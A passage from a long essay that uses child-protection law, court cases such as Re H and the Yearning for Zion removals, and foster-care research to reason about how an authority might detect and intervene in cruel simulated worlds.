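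Section 31, in *Part IV Care and Supervision*, sets out the full test. The court must be satisfied that the child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm, and that the cause is either care below what it would be reasonable to expect of a parent or the child being beyond parental control. Harm includes the effects of seeing or hearing someone else's ill-treatment. For harm to health or development, the court compares the child with "a similar child". According to The Transparency Project, a charity that explains family courts to the public, "significant" means serious enough to justify state intervention in a family's life. A care order gives the local authority parental responsibility and the final say, while a supervision order does not.

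| Step | New York | England |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Reasonable cause to suspect abuse or maltreatment | Reasonable cause to suspect significant harm |
| Access against the parents' wishes | Reasonable cause to suspect danger, to see the child; probable cause, to enter the home | An assessment order, or an emergency order if access is urgent |
| Emergency removal | Reasonable cause to believe there is imminent danger, and no time for a court order | Reasonable cause to believe significant harm is likely unless the child is moved |
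| Care before the full hearing | Imminent risk, weighed against the harm of removal | Reasonable grounds for believing the section 31 test is met |
| Finding against the parents | Preponderance of the evidence | Balance of probabilities, which is the same standard |
| Ending parenthood | Clear and convincing evidence | Balance of probabilities, but only as a last resort |

In *Re B* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a court should order adoption against the parents' wishes only when nothing else will do. England does not raise the standard of proof for these adoptions, whereas New York protects parents at this stage by requiring the judge to be surer of the facts. A legal system could require both greater certainty and a stronger need for the remedy.

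### What "likely" means

Section 31 also covers children who have not been harmed but are likely to be, so English judges have had to decide how likely the harm must be. In *Re H* (1996), a fifteen-year-old girl said that her mother's partner had sexually abused her for years. A jury acquitted him of rape. The local authority sought care orders for her three younger sisters, relying only on her allegations. The trial judge was more than a little suspicious of the man and thought there was a real possibility that she was telling the truth, but he did not find it more likely than not. He refused the orders, and the House of Lords, then the highest court, upheld his decision three to two.

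Lord Nicholls, for the majority, held that "likely" means a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore, given the nature and gravity of the feared harm, even if the harm is not more likely than not. A small chance of rape can therefore count when the same chance of a slap would not. But he also held that the court must base its forecast on facts proved on the balance of probabilities. Nobody had proved that the man abused the eldest girl, so the court had no basis for finding that her sisters were at risk. Lord Browne-Wilkinson dissented because he thought that evidence too weak to prove past abuse could still show a real risk of future abuse.

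Browne-Wilkinson's objection is strong. If there is a 45 per cent chance that a man raped one girl, most people would not leave him with her sister. The majority's rule treats that 45 per cent as zero. In *Re B* (2008), where the trial judge again could not decide whether the alleged abuser was guilty, the House of Lords kept the rule anyway. Lord Hoffmann explained that the law must treat a fact as having happened or not, with no room for a finding that it might have. Lady Hale gave a better reason. If courts could break up families on unproven suspicions, they would not be protecting children or parents from a well-meaning but mistaken state.

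In *Re H*, Lord Nicholls said that the more serious an allegation is, the less likely it is to be true, and so the stronger the evidence must be. Some judges took this to mean that grave allegations need a higher standard of proof. Lady Hale later held that the standard is always the simple balance of probabilities, and that a serious allegation is not necessarily an unlikely one. She used the example of an animal seen in Regent's Park, which is probably a dog if it is on a lawn where people walk their dogs, but may well be a lion if it is beside the open door of the zoo's lion enclosure.

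The lion example matters for simulated worlds because the likelihood of cruelty depends on the kind of company. A judge might reasonably guess that a company selling accounting software would protect its reputation and never keep a whole village in terror, but that would be a poor guess about a company that advertises a frightened village. Nobody yet knows how common cruelty is among world-builders in general.

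### How bad and how sure

How severe a harm is and how certain it is that the harm is happening are separate questions. An anonymous allegation of torture with no supporting evidence justifies a visit but not removing the child, while even conclusive proof that a boy goes to bed at midnight doesn't justify any intervention.

Some arithmetic shows how severity can affect the certainty a judge should want. Suppose the probability that an allegation is true is p. If the judge acts and it is false, the mistake costs W. If the judge does nothing and it is true, the mistake costs M. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when

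p > W / (W + M)

If wrongly acting and wrongly doing nothing are equally bad, the judge should act when the probability of harm is above one half, which is the preponderance standard. If wrongly acting is three times as bad, the probability must be above three quarters. If wrongly doing nothing is nine times as bad, a probability above one tenth is enough. A home visit does limited damage when the report is false, so suspicion justifies one.

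Blackmun and the New York judges disagreed with their opponents mostly about W and M. In *Santosky*, Blackmun thought M was modest because a child whose parents kept their rights would just remain in foster care. This is the weakest part of his opinion, because years in temporary homes can do lasting damage. Jed Santosky had been in care since he was three days old. In *Tammie Z*, M was the harm of sending a neglected child home.

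The formula would let a court act on Browne-Wilkinson's 45 per cent if the feared harm were bad enough, but the House of Lords refused to allow this. It also assumes that acting on a true allegation does no harm, whereas Kaye's point in *Nicholson* was that a child can be in real danger at home and still be worse off in care.

### Why a better home is not enough

A different threshold would depend only on what is best for the child. Gheaus would give a baby to the best available parent, and many hospital ethics committees say they decide by the child's best interests when parents refuse treatment. Douglas Diekema, an American paediatrician and ethicist, argued in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004) that this is the wrong test for state intervention. Parents make choices every day that are not the best for a particular child, such as moving to a worse school district for a job,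 and nobody treats these as grounds for the state to step in. He proposed that the state should intervene only when a parent's decision puts the child at significant risk of serious harm.

Diekema added that the harm must be imminent, the treatment must be necessary and proven to work, and its expected benefits must clearly outweigh its burdens. No less intrusive option should be able to prevent the harm. The state should be willing to do the same in all similar cases, and most parents should agree that it was acting reasonably. His test concerns medical decisions, but it closely resembles the New York rules on removal.

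Officials applying the harm test have to recognise serious setbacks to a child, on which people largely agree, but they don't have to rank acceptable homes, where there is less agreement. Defenders of the best-interests test reply that harm is no clearer an idea, since nobody can say what harms a child without some view of the child's interests. That is true, but a judge can recognise that a broken arm is bad for a child without a complete theory of the child's interests.

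Most systems use the tests in sequence. In New York and England alike, the court first decides whether the parents' care has crossed the threshold, and only then asks what would be best for the child. Blackmun, quoting earlier opinions, doubted that a state could constitutionally break up a family merely because it thought this would be in the child's best interest. Several reasons support that order:

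- Nearly every child could have a better home somewhere, so no family would be safe from a state that looked for one.
- Officials tend to think that a better home is one like their own.
- Removal hurts the child, and the better home may not exist. Blackmun noted that children can spend years moving between institutions and temporary placements after a court has cut their ties to their parents.

These reasons do not apply equally to a simulated world. Officials would still be poor judges of how other people should live, but a change of controller need not move anyone. The villagers could keep their houses, friends and memories and never notice the change, so the pain of removal, a major reason the threshold is high for families, might be close to zero. An authority could therefore justify replacing a bad builder over less serious harm than a state needs to take a child. It still should not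 replace him merely because another builder would be a little kinder, since that would subject the villagers to the officials' taste.

### The Yearning for Zion Ranch

In 2008, Texas tried to treat a closed community as a single household. The Yearning for Zion Ranch, near Eldorado, belonged to the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous sect separate from the mainstream Mormon church. In late March, a caller told a family-violence hotline that she was sixteen, lived on the ranch and had a much older husband who beat her. Police and caseworkers entered with a warrant on 3 April. They did not find her, and investigators later suspected that the caller was a woman in Colorado with no connection to the ranch.

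On the ranch, officials found pregnant teenagers and signs of marriages between girls and grown men. The Texas Department of Family and Protective Services removed every child there, first counted as 468 and later as 439, after it accepted that some of the young women were adults. The department argued that the ranch was in effect a single household whose shared beliefs encouraged under-age marriage, so the girls were growing up to be victims and the boys to be abusers. After a two-day hearing with hundreds of lawyers, the trial judge kept all the children in state custody.

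Thirty-eight mothers appealed. Texas law required the department to show a danger to each child's physical health or safety, an urgent need for immediate removal, and reasonable efforts to avoid it. The evidence had to be enough to satisfy "a person of ordinary prudence and caution". In *In re Steed* (2008), the Texas Court of Appeals in Austin held that the department had failed on all of these:

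- A belief system does not by itself put a child in physical danger, and the department's own witnesses accepted that not every family on the ranch was polygamous or allowed its daughters to marry young.
- The department had identified about twenty women and girls who became pregnant between thirteen and seventeen, but only five of them were still minors. It had no evidence that anyone had abused boys or girls who had not reached puberty.
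- The department's witnesses also acknowledged that the ranch contained separate families in separate households, so evidence against one was not evidence against the rest.
- No one had tried anything short of removal.

A week later the Supreme Court of Texas agreed that removing the children was not warranted. It said the trial judge could have protected them in other ways, such as ordering suspected abusers out of their homes or forbidding families to leave the county. Justice O'Neill, joined by two colleagues, would have kept the pubescent girls in care. She thought there was good evidence that they were in danger, and that the department had done what it reasonably could when mothers and children would not give accurate names and ages. The children went home in early June.

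In December 2008, the department reported that twelve girls on the ranch had been sexually abused and had been married at ages from twelve to fifteen. In 2011, a Texas jury sentenced the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, to life in prison for sexually assaulting two girls. The department was right that the community was hiding serious crimes, but the appeal judges were also right to reject its evidence against the parents of toddlers and small boys. O'Neill's opinion is most consistent with both conclusions, because the later findings concerned the group she had wanted to protect.

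Unlike the ranch, a simulated village has a single builder who controls all of it. If he has set everyone's capacity for fear to the maximum, proof of that setting applies to every villager, and the household theory works. If one villager beats his wife, the finding concerns one household, as it did in Texas, and is no ground for taking the village from its builder unless the builder arranged the violence or refused to stop it. A design document that describes a religion with human sacrifices is a reason for an authority to investigate, but it does not prove that anyone has died.

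### A ladder for a simulated world

Officials can apply a threshold only if they know what would meet it. The following table, adapted from New York's steps, gives examples of what would count as a specific fact about the studio's village.

| Step | Strength of evidence | Facts that would count |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | Reasonable suspicion | An employee's dated account of what she saw; an advertisement offering subscribers a terrified village |
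| Interview inhabitants without the builder listening | Reasonable suspicion of serious danger, plus the builder's refusal to allow it | A report from somebody whose job gave them a view of the village, with details an outsider could not guess |
| Search the machine | Probable cause, plus the builder's refusal of access | Copied logs showing the fear setting at maximum; matching accounts from two engineers who had not spoken to each other |
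| Take emergency control without a court order | Reasonable belief that grave harm is imminent, and no time to reach a judge | A massacre scripted for tonight; a scheduled deletion |
| Make a finding of cruelty | More likely than not | Full records linking the harm to the builder's choices, with the inhabitants' accounts checked against them |
| End the builder's control permanently | Clear and convincing evidence | Proof that he went on, or restored the cruel settings, after a court had ordered him to stop |

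Keeping a simulated world private, buying a great deal of electricity or having unpleasant taste in fiction would not count as specific evidence that a builder is harming anyone. Refusing to let an inspector in would not count either. As in New York, the authority could respond to a refusal by asking a judge for permission to enter, but the judge would still need evidence of harm. Otherwise an authority could create its own grounds for a search by asking to come in and being refused.

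The emergency row depends on whether officials measure time by their own clock or the inhabitants'. In a village running at a thousand times normal speed, the hour it takes to telephone a judge lasts nearly six weeks for the inhabitants. The 24 hours that New York gives a caseworker to begin would last almost three years, and the 60 days to reach a conclusion would last 164 years. In such a village, nearly every serious harm is imminent, and there is almost never time for a court order. Officials would use the emergency power routinely, which is what Kaye criticised in New York City. It would be better to let the authority require the builder to slow or briefly pause the village when it has the evidence needed for a search. If slowing the village harms no one inside, W is small, and the formula supports acting on weaker evidence.

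Cause may be easier to prove than it is with families. Kaye noted that the source of a child's emotional injury can be unclear, but a studio's records would show who changed the weather and when. A court could even run a copy of the village with a milder winter to see whether the fear went away, but the people in the copy would be inhabitants too, and the comparison would require someone to live through the harsh winter.

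Deciding how severe the harm must be is harder, because New York and England both rely on a standard of ordinary parenting. New York courts ask what a reasonable and prudent parent would have done, and English courts compare the child with a similar child. There is no established group of ordinary builders to compare a builder with, and no similar people outside the simulation to compare the villagers with. New York's definition of neglect includes "allowing to be inflicted harm". Read literally, it would make a builder neglectful whenever a villager caught a cold, since the builder could have prevented colds.

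A workable threshold for intervention probably lies between two baselines. The lower is ordinary human life, by which a village with illnesses and funerals passes if its people fare about as well as people outside. This is too lenient, because many people outside suffer harms that nobody can prevent, while the builder could easily prevent them in the village. The higher baseline is the best life the builder could provide, which is the best-interests test again and would leave every builder open to intervention. A threshold between the two would cover severe suffering that the builder caused or could easily end, unless ending it would take away something the inhabitants themselves value. The studio's reign of terror clearly meets that test, but a village whose people grow old does not if they would choose to go on aging if asked.

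## How often does child protection err, and what do its errors cost?

A carefully worded threshold works only if officials correctly judge which families have crossed it. They can break up a family that was doing no serious harm, or leave a child with parents who go on to hurt her. American agencies publish detailed annual figures, but these are much clearer about how often the agencies act than about how often they are right.

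### From the hotline to a finding

The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment* reports compile data that states submit to the federal government. The latest, published in January 2026, covers the year to September 2024. Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on an advocacy blog, gives the main counts, and CWLA (2026), an association of child welfare agencies, gives the number of deaths.

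| Stage | Number in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Allegations that reached an agency | About 4,365,000 |
| Allegations the agency accepted, for an investigation or a milder response | 2,058,720 |
| Children whom states recorded as victims | 532,228 |
| Deaths from abuse or neglect | 1,773 |

Agencies turned away more than half of the allegations, usually because the caller described nothing that counted as abuse or neglect, gave too little information, or raised a problem that another agency handles. Investigators confirmed harm to 15.8 per cent of the children in the accepted cases and found too little evidence for 56.2 per cent. Most of the others either went through a milder process that ends without a finding or lived in an investigated family without being the subject of any allegation. Investigators confirmed harm to about 22 per cent of the children on whom they made a finding either way.

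The other 78 per cent were not all false alarms, because investigators can fail to confirm real maltreatment when a baby can't describe what happened or an adult lies. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which a hotline call predicted later reports and a child's development almost as well as a confirmed report did. If that is right, an investigator's finding adds little information beyond the call itself, and nobody knows how often the system confirms a false report or fails to confirm a true one.

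The findings also depend heavily on local rules. New Jersey recorded 1.2 victims for every 1,000 children and Maine 15.4, but actual rates of abuse and neglect are unlikely to differ nearly thirteenfold. New York recently raised the standard of evidence caseworkers must meet from "some credible evidence" to a preponderance, and Texas narrowed its definition of neglect. Each state cited its change as a reason for recording fewer victims.

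Finkelhor and Saito (2026), in *Updated Trends in Child Maltreatment, 2024*, note that confirmed cases have fallen over time although overall reports have risen, so a growing reluctance to report can't explain the fall. Agencies could have become stricter about which cases they confirm. Even the number of deaths is uncertain. It fell from 1,979 to 1,773 in a single year, but the combined drop in five states was larger than the national drop, and according to Child Welfare Monitor all five acknowledged that their drops came from changes or errors in how they counted.

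### How many children the system reaches

Different children come to an agency's notice each year, so the share who do at some point in childhood is much larger than the annual figures suggest. In *Lifetime Prevalence of Investigating Child Maltreatment Among US Children*, Kim and colleagues (2017) estimated that 37.4 per cent of American children go through an investigation before they turn eighteen. They applied the rates at which children of each age came under investigation between 2003 and 2014 to a hypothetical group of children from birth to eighteen. Kim and Drake (2019), cited in *Childhood Prevalence of Involvement with the Child Protection System in Quebec*, estimated that about 32 per cent of children in 28 states and the District of Columbia are reported at least once by the age of twelve.

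In *The Prevalence of Confirmed Maltreatment Among US Children, 2004 to 2011*, Wildeman, Emanuel and colleagues (2014) made the equivalent estimate for confirmed cases, which was 12.5 per cent according to GBH's *Odds of Abuse and Mistreatment Add Up Over Children's Lives* (2014). The two estimates cover slightly different years, but together they suggest that about two thirds of the children agencies investigate never have a confirmed case.

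Whether it is reasonable to investigate so many families to find the children who need help depends partly on whether investigations do harm. Researchers have linked contact with child protection to worsening health among parents, according to *Inequities in child protective services contact among First Nations and non-First Nations*, a study of Manitoba, Canada. The link doesn't prove that the contact caused the decline, since agencies tend to visit families who are already in crisis, but it is a reason to doubt that visits are harmless to innocent families.

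### Strict and lenient investigators

It is harder to find out whether removal helps a child. *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (Doyle, 2007) cites a study of young people about to turn eighteen in foster care, in which two thirds of the boys and half of the girls had a history of delinquency. We can't conclude from this that foster care harmed them, because agencies remove children from the most dangerous homes, and many would have done badly if they had stayed.

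Doyle got round this problem by using the office rota, which assigns each new case to the next investigator in line. Some investigators recommend removal more readily than others, so one of two similar children can be removed and the other left at home because their reports arrived an hour apart.

Suppose 1,000 children go to strict investigators, who remove 50 of them, and 1,000 similar children go to lenient investigators, who remove 10. Over the next few years, 245 children in the first group and 250 in the second have new abuse reports. Because the rota made the groups alike, researchers can attribute the five fewer reports to the 40 extra removals. For those 40 children, removal lowered the chance of another report by 5/40, or 12.5 percentage points.

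The comparison shows the effect of removal only in cases where investigators would disagree. It can't show what removal does for a child whom every investigator would remove, because strict and lenient investigators treat her the same way. It also depends on the assumption that investigators affect children's later lives only through the decision to remove them or not.

Doyle studied school-age children in Illinois and found that removal harmed them. According to later researchers, his results include a fall of about $1,300 in quarterly earnings in adulthood and a 300 per cent increase in juvenile delinquency.

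Gross and Baron (2022), in *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, used the same design in Michigan and found the opposite. They followed 186,250 pupils through 242,233 investigations between 2008 and 2016. For the doubtful cases, removal had these effects:

- The chance that somebody would report new abuse or neglect fell by 13.2 percentage points, from 25.5 per cent.
- The chance of a confirmed new case fell by 5.3 points, which is more than half.
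- Attendance rose by about ten school days a year.
- Mathematics scores rose by 0.36 of a standard deviation, roughly from the 33rd percentile in the state to the 46th. This estimate is less certain, being significant only at the 10 per cent level.
- Juvenile delinquency seemed to fall, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on.

Removed children were no better off in the first year, but gains appeared three to five years after removal, when most were back with their parents. While a child is in care, Michigan pays for drug treatment, parenting classes or counseling for the parents, and a judge must agree that the home is safe before the child returns. Gross and Baron conclude that the parents had probably improved. Adults who had mistreated a child were less likely to mistreat any child years later if the state had removed that child. Baron and Gross (2022), in *Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison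 Pipeline*, also report that Michigan parents had less contact with the criminal justice system after a placement. Families that received services without a removal showed little or no benefit.

Illinois's foster children stayed in care longer than those of any other state at the time, with a median stay more than two years longer than in Michigan's more recent system. In 1998, 45 per cent of them lived in three or more homes, compared with 31 per cent in Michigan over the later period. Gross and Baron think these long stays and frequent moves, along with national reforms that shortened stays and placed more children with relatives, most likely explain why Illinois did so much worse than Michigan. They found less evidence that the two states were removing different kinds of children.

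Bald, Chyn and colleagues studied Rhode Island in *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes*, circulated in 2019 and published in 2022. According to Gross and Baron, the earlier version covered about 12,000 children and found substantial gains for girls under six, but no clear effect on anyone else. Gross and Baron object that it included only confirmed cases. The investigator who decides on removal also decides whether to confirm the allegation, so a strict investigator's confirmed cases may include milder ones that a lenient colleague would have dismissed. In that case, the two investigators' confirmed cases are not comparable. When Gross and Baron restricted their own data to confirmed cases, the benefits of removal looked much smaller.

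The Michigan study is also limited because it left out sexual abuse cases and children too young for school, who are much more likely than older children to enter foster care after an investigation. Together, the three studies suggest that a doubtful removal can help or harm a child, depending largely on how long she stays away, how often she moves, and what happens to her parents in the meantime.

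The design also shows that investigators make errors, even when we can't tell which decisions were right. In Michigan, investigators removed children in about 3 per cent of cases. Among investigators covering the same area, the removal rate was 2.1 percentage points below average at the 10th percentile and 2.4 points above it at the 90th. Some of that gap is chance, because each investigator handled only about 315 cases. But Gross and Baron estimate that for about 5 per cent of the children, the choice of investigator could decide the outcome. Whichever decision was right for one of these children, some of the investigators on the rota would have made the wrong one.

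### Unequal attention

American agencies reach some groups of children more than others. Kim and colleagues' estimate of 37.4 per cent for all children rises to 53.0 per cent for African American children. *What kind of “poverty” predicts CPS contact* gives comparable national figures of 28 per cent for white children and 32 per cent for Latinx children. Up to 10 per cent of Black children and 15 per cent of Native American children enter foster care by the age of eighteen, compared with 6 per cent of all children.

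These gaps alone don't measure bias, because they could arise if Black children suffer more harm on average or if callers and officials are quicker to suspect their parents. Poverty complicates both explanations. In Michigan, low-income children made up 83 per cent of children under investigation but 49 per cent of public school pupils. About two thirds of the maltreatment that states confirm is neglect, and a home without enough food can look like neglect even when the parents can't afford more. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how similar children from each group fared when the agency left them at home.

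Some agencies now use software to score families for risk. *Data and Automation in Child Welfare* (2026), a reading list from Georgetown Law's Privacy Center that is mostly critical of such tools, describes one that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to screen calls. It summarises a 2022 study by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, who found that a risk-scoring tool would have widened racial disparities if it had made the decisions alone. Staff who could overrule the tool made less unequal decisions than either the tool or the staff would have made separately. An authority that used software to look for cruel simulated worlds would have a similar reason to let people overrule it, though those people would need grounds of their own for doing so.

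### Children whom an agency already knew

Indiana's Department of Child Services reviewed 276 child deaths in 2024 and attributed 59 to abuse or neglect by a caregiver (Indiana Public Media, 2026). Forty-two of the 59 children were under three. Fifteen of the children in the department's report had been victims before. If all fifteen are among the 59, the state had already had warning about roughly a quarter of the children who died from abuse or neglect. The share would probably be higher if it included children who had been reported but not confirmed as victims.

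An agency that investigates more than a third of all children will have had contact with many of those who later die, even if being investigated does not predict death. A figure like this therefore does not by itself show negligence, though people often read it that way and are sometimes right. The comparison is rougher for children under three, who have had less time to be investigated. A better test would be whether the agency had learned something that distinguished these families from the thousands of others it left alone.

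Predicting which children will die from abuse or neglect is difficult because such deaths are so rare. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025) put the rate at 2.73 for every 100,000 children. In 2024, states recorded fewer than one death for every thousand allegations they accepted, and some of the children who died had never been the subject of an allegation. A caseworker whose only aim was to prevent deaths would have to pick out the one family in a thousand where a child would die, or remove a great many children who would have survived at home.

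Less extreme failures are much more common. According to CWLA, 376,818 of the 532,228 victims in 2024 were first-time victims, so up to 29 per cent may have had a confirmed case before. In those cases, the agency's first response was not enough to prevent further maltreatment.

### Searching every world

Only about one in four or five children on whom child-protection agencies make a finding is a confirmed victim, even though someone had a reason to report each case. An authority that searched simulated worlds without suspicion would confirm victims at a far lower rate, even with an excellent test.

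Suppose 100 of 100,000 simulated worlds are cruel. The authority's software flags 90 per cent of the cruel worlds and 5 per cent of the others.

| | Cruel worlds | Other worlds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| No alarm | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are right, which is less than 2 per cent. If p is the share of worlds that are cruel, s the share of cruel worlds that the test flags, and f the share of other worlds that it flags by mistake, the share of alarms that are right is

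p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The trouble is that p is only one in a thousand here. If the authority used the same software only on worlds that an employee had specifically reported, and 20 out of every 100 such worlds were cruel, it would flag 18 cruel worlds and 4 others, so about 82 per cent of its alarms would be right. To get even half of its alarms right when searching every world, the authority would need software that wrongly flagged fewer than one world in a thousand.

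A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate, 81 cruel worlds and about 250 others would still be flagged, so nearly a quarter of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the mistakes would probably be related. A village whose inhabitants love staging tragedies might set off both tests, because both would check for screams.

The false alarms are a strong reason not to seize a world because software flagged it, but a weaker reason not to look again. If an inspector needed a week to check each alarm, checking all 5,085 would take about a hundred working years, or slightly over a year for each of the 90 cruel worlds uncovered. Many people would think that work worthwhile if each cruel world held several hundred terrified people.

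The owners of the other 99,900 worlds would also lose some privacy in the search. Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector, which forgets everything except evidence of crime, would reduce that loss but not eliminate it. If the inspector made mistakes at the same rate as the software, it would remember and report 4,995 builders who had done nothing cruel. Somebody would have to clear their names, and some of these builders would have to explain private things to a stranger.

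### Which costs carry over

Villagers could keep their homes and friends under a new controller, so a mistaken removal might harm them far less than it harms a child. But Illinois also moved children repeatedly and kept them away for years. During a legal dispute over who should own a village, an authority might similarly pass it from one temporary custodian to another, each with different ideas about how to manage the weather and the food supply.

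The main benefit in Michigan is less likely to carry over to simulated inhabitants. The children did better because their parents changed, and wanting their children back gave the parents a strong reason to change. A hobbyist who loved his village might respond the same way. A studio that had made money from the villagers' fear would want the village back only if it could still make money, and a court would have to check that the improvement lasted. Checking should be easier than with parents, because the court could inspect the simulation's settings instead of judging whether someone had stopped drinking.

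Builders would suffer the harms that wrongly accused parents suffer. A hobbyist might find an investigation humiliating and lose sleep over it. A company would mostly lose money, which is a smaller harm than losing a child. An authority might also repeat child protection's unequal attention by inspecting small builders, who can't afford lawyers, more often than large companies with far more inhabitants.

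Missing a cruel simulated world could do much more harm than missing one abused child. If 500 terrified villagers live at a thousand times normal speed, a year's delay in the outside world means 500,000 years of terror between them. Mistakes would also be more correlated than they are with families. A caseworker's misjudgment of one family applies only to that family, but if a studio sells 10,000 copies of the same village, an inspector who wrongly approves it has approved every copy.

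An authority would also find it harder to discover its mistakes. Indiana can review a child's death because there is a body, a hospital record and usually a relative who asks questions. If a builder deletes a simulated village, there may be nothing to review. An authority would therefore need builders to record every deletion and keep enough information to show what happened. It should also assign cases to inspectors by rota, so that researchers could compare strict inspectors with lenient ones, as they did in Michigan. Later, it should send a different inspector to a sample of the worlds it had decided to leave alone.

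## Who would notice cruelty in a closed world, and could its inhabitants be believed?

An authority can send a second inspector only to worlds it already knows about. Child protection agencies learn of most families from adults outside the home who see the child and report what worries them. The Children's Bureau found that people who met the child through their jobs made 70.9 per cent of the reports that American agencies accepted in 2023. Police and other legal staff made 21.4 per cent of all reports, school staff 21.1 per cent and medical staff 11.2 per cent, while friends, neighbours and relatives made 14.8 per cent. Most of these professionals were not looking for abuse. A teacher, for example, sees the same children every weekday and after a few months can tell when one of them has stopped talking.

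A simulated village may have a school too, but its teacher lives under the same builder as her pupils and can't ring a hotline.

### When the schools closed

American schools closed in March 2020. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026), the rate of allegations had been rising until then. It fell sharply in 2020, rose only slightly in 2021 and had almost recovered by 2023. The pandemic also kept children away from doctors and relatives, so the national figures don't show how much of the drop came from closing schools.

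In Virginia, educators made up 14.8 per cent of the people who reported suspected abuse or neglect in the 2021 fiscal year, when many pupils were learning from home. Their share was 24.3 per cent the next year and 25.9 per cent in each of the two years after that, according to the state Department of Social Services' *CPS Fact Sheet SFY2024*.

While schools were closed, investigators confirmed harm to a slightly larger share of the children they dealt with. The share was 16.7 per cent in 2019, 17.6 in 2020, 17.8 in 2021 and 16.1 in 2022. The missing reports were therefore probably a little weaker than the ones that continued, which gives some support to the idea that they were mostly false alarms. But the number of confirmed victims per 1,000 children also fell in 2020 and 2021. Either families became safer during the pandemic, or investigators never learned of some children they would have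 recognised as victims. We can't tell which from the reports, because the people who might have known were no longer seeing the children.

### Sara Sharif

A parent can produce the same effect for one child. In March 2023, staff at Sara Sharif's primary school in Surrey, England, saw bruises on her face and told the council's children's services, which closed the case within days. In April her father took her out of school, saying he would teach her at home. He and her stepmother killed her that August, when she was ten, and a jury convicted both of murder in December 2024. The local safeguarding partnership reviewed the case and reported in November 2025 that a home-education officer had tried to visit Sara the day before she died, but had gone to the family's old address.

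Parents in England have a right to educate their children at home, and most who do are hiding nothing. When Sara died, councils had no compulsory register of these children. In December 2024 the government introduced legislation to create one, and to require parents to get the council's consent before withdrawing a child under child-protection investigation from school. It isn't clear that either rule would have saved Sara, because the council already knew she was at home and had closed her case before her father withdrew her.

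A register of simulated worlds would have the same weakness. It would give an authority a useful list of addresses, but somebody would still have to go and look. Sara's teachers had at least seen her bruises before she disappeared from view, whereas no outsider has ever seen the inhabitants of a simulated village that has been private since its first day.

### Who could take the teacher's place?

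Many builders would rent their computers from a hosting company, so a law could require hosts to report signs of cruelty. American law already requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find on their services, though it doesn't make them search for it. A similar duty would cover an engineer who came across the studio's fear settings while repairing a fault. But the engineer would have to know how those settings affect the inhabitants, which makes cruelty harder to recognise there than in a photograph of an abused child. The builder might also encrypt everything, leaving the host with little to report. The law wouldn't cover a hobbyist who runs a simulated village on his own computer, because he has no host.

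The studio's own staff are closer to teachers, because they see the village every day at work. A law could oblige them to report, as New York obliges teachers and doctors. But the studio pays them, and an employee who reports her employer may want to stay anonymous. Texas and Arkansas, by contrast, banned anonymous calls to their child-abuse hotlines shortly before the 2024 reporting year. Allegations then fell by about 6 per cent in Texas and 10 per cent in Arkansas, although the bans may not explain the whole drop. Supporters of these bans say anonymous calls are frivolous and put families through needless investigations. Child Welfare Monitor replies that research shows such calls save children's lives. Few people may know how a particular village works, so an authority that refused anonymous reports about simulated worlds might receive hardly any reports.

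Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the largest AI organisations appoint somebody to represent the interests of digital minds. The job could be part-time at first, but they want its resources and independence to grow until government regulation takes over. Until then, a studio that adopted the proposal would choose the person responsible for challenging its treatment of its inhabitants.

The villagers could also speak for themselves, if the law made every builder provide a postbox whose letters went to the authority. They would need to know that letters in this box reach an official who can help. They would not need to be told that they live in a simulation, which a builder might object, perhaps rightly, would distress them. The postbox would also have to copy each letter, as the villager wrote it, to a machine outside the builder's control. Otherwise he could destroy the letter, or restore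 the village to the morning before she wrote it. With the copy, restoring the village would expose him, because the authority would hold a letter that its writer had no memory of writing, about a day that nobody in the village had lived through.

Bostrom and Shulman's digital inspector could see more than a host, an employee or a frightened letter-writer. But it would still need to know where the simulation was, and because it would forget everything except its verdict, nobody could check what it had seen.

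### How to ask

Whoever gets inside will want to question the villagers. People who interview children have learned, partly through disasters, how badly questioning can go. In the 1980s, parents and prosecutors in California accused staff at the McMartin Preschool of abusing hundreds of children. Interviewers had pressed the children with suggestive questions, praised the answers they wanted and told them what other children had said. After years of proceedings, prosecutors had won no convictions.

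The psychologists Sena Garven, James Wood and their colleagues tested these methods in a 1998 study. A man visited a childcare centre and read a story to children aged three to six. A week later, interviewers asked the children about things he had done and things he had not. Children who heard only suggestive questions were wrong about 17 per cent of the time. Children whose interviewers also used the praise and pressure from the McMartin interviews were wrong about 58 per cent of the time, after less than five minutes of questioning.

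Michelle Leichtman and Stephen Ceci showed in 1995 that children can repeat a false account to someone who had no part in planting it. A stranger called Sam Stone visited a nursery for a couple of minutes and did nothing wrong. Some of the children had already heard stories about his clumsiness, and over the following weeks interviewers asked them leading questions about a torn book and a dirty teddy bear. Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked what had happened. Among the three- and four-year-olds who had heard the stories and been asked the leading questions, 72 per cent said that Sam had torn the book, dirtied the bear, or both. Ceci later showed recordings of such interviews to professionals who work with child witnesses, and they were poor at telling which children were accurate.

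Interviewers therefore learn to begin with open requests, such as "tell me what happened", and to avoid questions that contain their own answer. They also try to talk to the child early, before other adults have discussed the events with her. An inspector of simulated worlds should do the same. Adult villagers are less suggestible than three-year-olds, but they may never have imagined that anyone controls their weather. If an inspector asks whether somebody outside is making them afraid, she gives them an explanation that they may sincerely repeat to everyone who asks. It would be safer to ask what last winter was like.

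An interviewer could measure how her wording affects the answers by copying a simulated villager and phrasing the question differently for each copy. No researcher can do that with a child. But after the test, someone would have to arrange for each copy to go on living or end its life.

### Consent that the maker wrote

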